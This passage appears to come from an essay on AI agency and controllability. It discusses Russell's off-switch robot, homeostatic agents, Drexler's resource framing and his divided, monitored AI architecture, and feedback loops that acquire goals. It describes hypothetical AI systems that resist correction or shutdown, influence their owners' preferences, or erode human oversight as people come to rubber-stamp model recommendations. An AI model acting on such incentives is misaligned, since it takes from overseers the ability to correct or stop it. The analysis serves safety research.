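The reference value for Russell's robot is its owner's preferences, which it has to infer from what she does. When she reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as information about her preferences and has no reason to stop her. But this works only while the robot is still uncertain about what she prefers, and it still has an incentive to change her preferences.

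Supporters of homeostatic designs expect these agents to accept correction more readily, because an agent close to its targets has little to lose. That may be true if resisting has some drawback for the agent, but without one, even a small loss is a reason to resist. An agent far from its targets has much more to lose, and this is when people are most likely to want to intervene.

### AI as a resource

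The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that designers need to build either kind of agent. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) argues that people wrongly imagine advanced AI as a creature with its own goals and a will to survive. He prefers to think of it as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct. On this view, the AI itself is a resource for people, whereas the dispute about agency is over whether the environment is a resource for the agent.

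Drexler's main argument is that AI systems and organisms are selected differently. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to preserve themselves leave no descendants. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods by how well the resulting system performs tasks, not by whether it survives. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, which people select for usefulness and which often do worse in the wild. He concludes that AI systems don't develop a drive to survive by default, and that they mostly act when someone gives them a task.

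Drexler accepts that some systems pursue goals. Language models learn from texts by people who want power and a long life, and they can reproduce their behaviour. He also accepts the arguments for instrumental convergence, but only for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reason about them. But he thinks goals learned from human examples depend on context and are easier to change than drives that shape a whole organism. He worries more about systems that are too good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms, for instance, do what their makers selected them to do, and in his view they cause addiction and polarisation.

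For large projects, Drexler suggests dividing the work as organisations do. Suppose a city wants to restore a river. Some AI models draft alternative plans and others evaluate them. People choose a plan or ask for changes. Other systems then carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, while a further group monitors the results. Each system can be as intelligent as possible, because the safeguard is the limit on what it may do. Drexler says this arrangement reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

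He also thinks his side has less to prove, because he only needs to show that some designs for capable AI don't become dangerous agents, while people who think capable AI is inherently dangerous must show that every sufficiently capable system does. This is fair as a claim about what is possible, but many people who worry about AI need only the weaker claim that someone will build a dangerous system, which could happen even if safe designs exist.

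Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services proposal suggested that advanced AI need not be an agent or seek power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes up this proposal but adds that there may still be pressures in that direction. Economic pressure is plausible because a system that never waits for approval will often be faster and cheaper than one that does. Safer designs must therefore either compete with such systems or help prevent them. Homeostatic agents face the same problem, since an agent that stops when it has enough may lose out to one that doesn't.

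Cybernetics suggests another difficulty for Drexler, because a feedback loop can have a goal even if none of its parts does. Suppose a program repeatedly prompts a language model with no aims for the next step towards a sales target, then feeds back the results. If a supplier drops out, the model suggests another, and sales recover. By Powers's test, a system has a goal if it protects some variable from disturbances, so the program and model together have a sales goal.

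Drexler's arrangement is a loop of this kind, in which people set the reference value by choosing the plan. He could reply that it stays safe as long as people keep choosing the plan. But if a competitor works faster, the city may be tempted to let a model choose the plans too. Even if people still make the final decision, they may have time only to approve whatever the model recommends. Wiener's operator similarly had a working switch but too little information to know when to use it.
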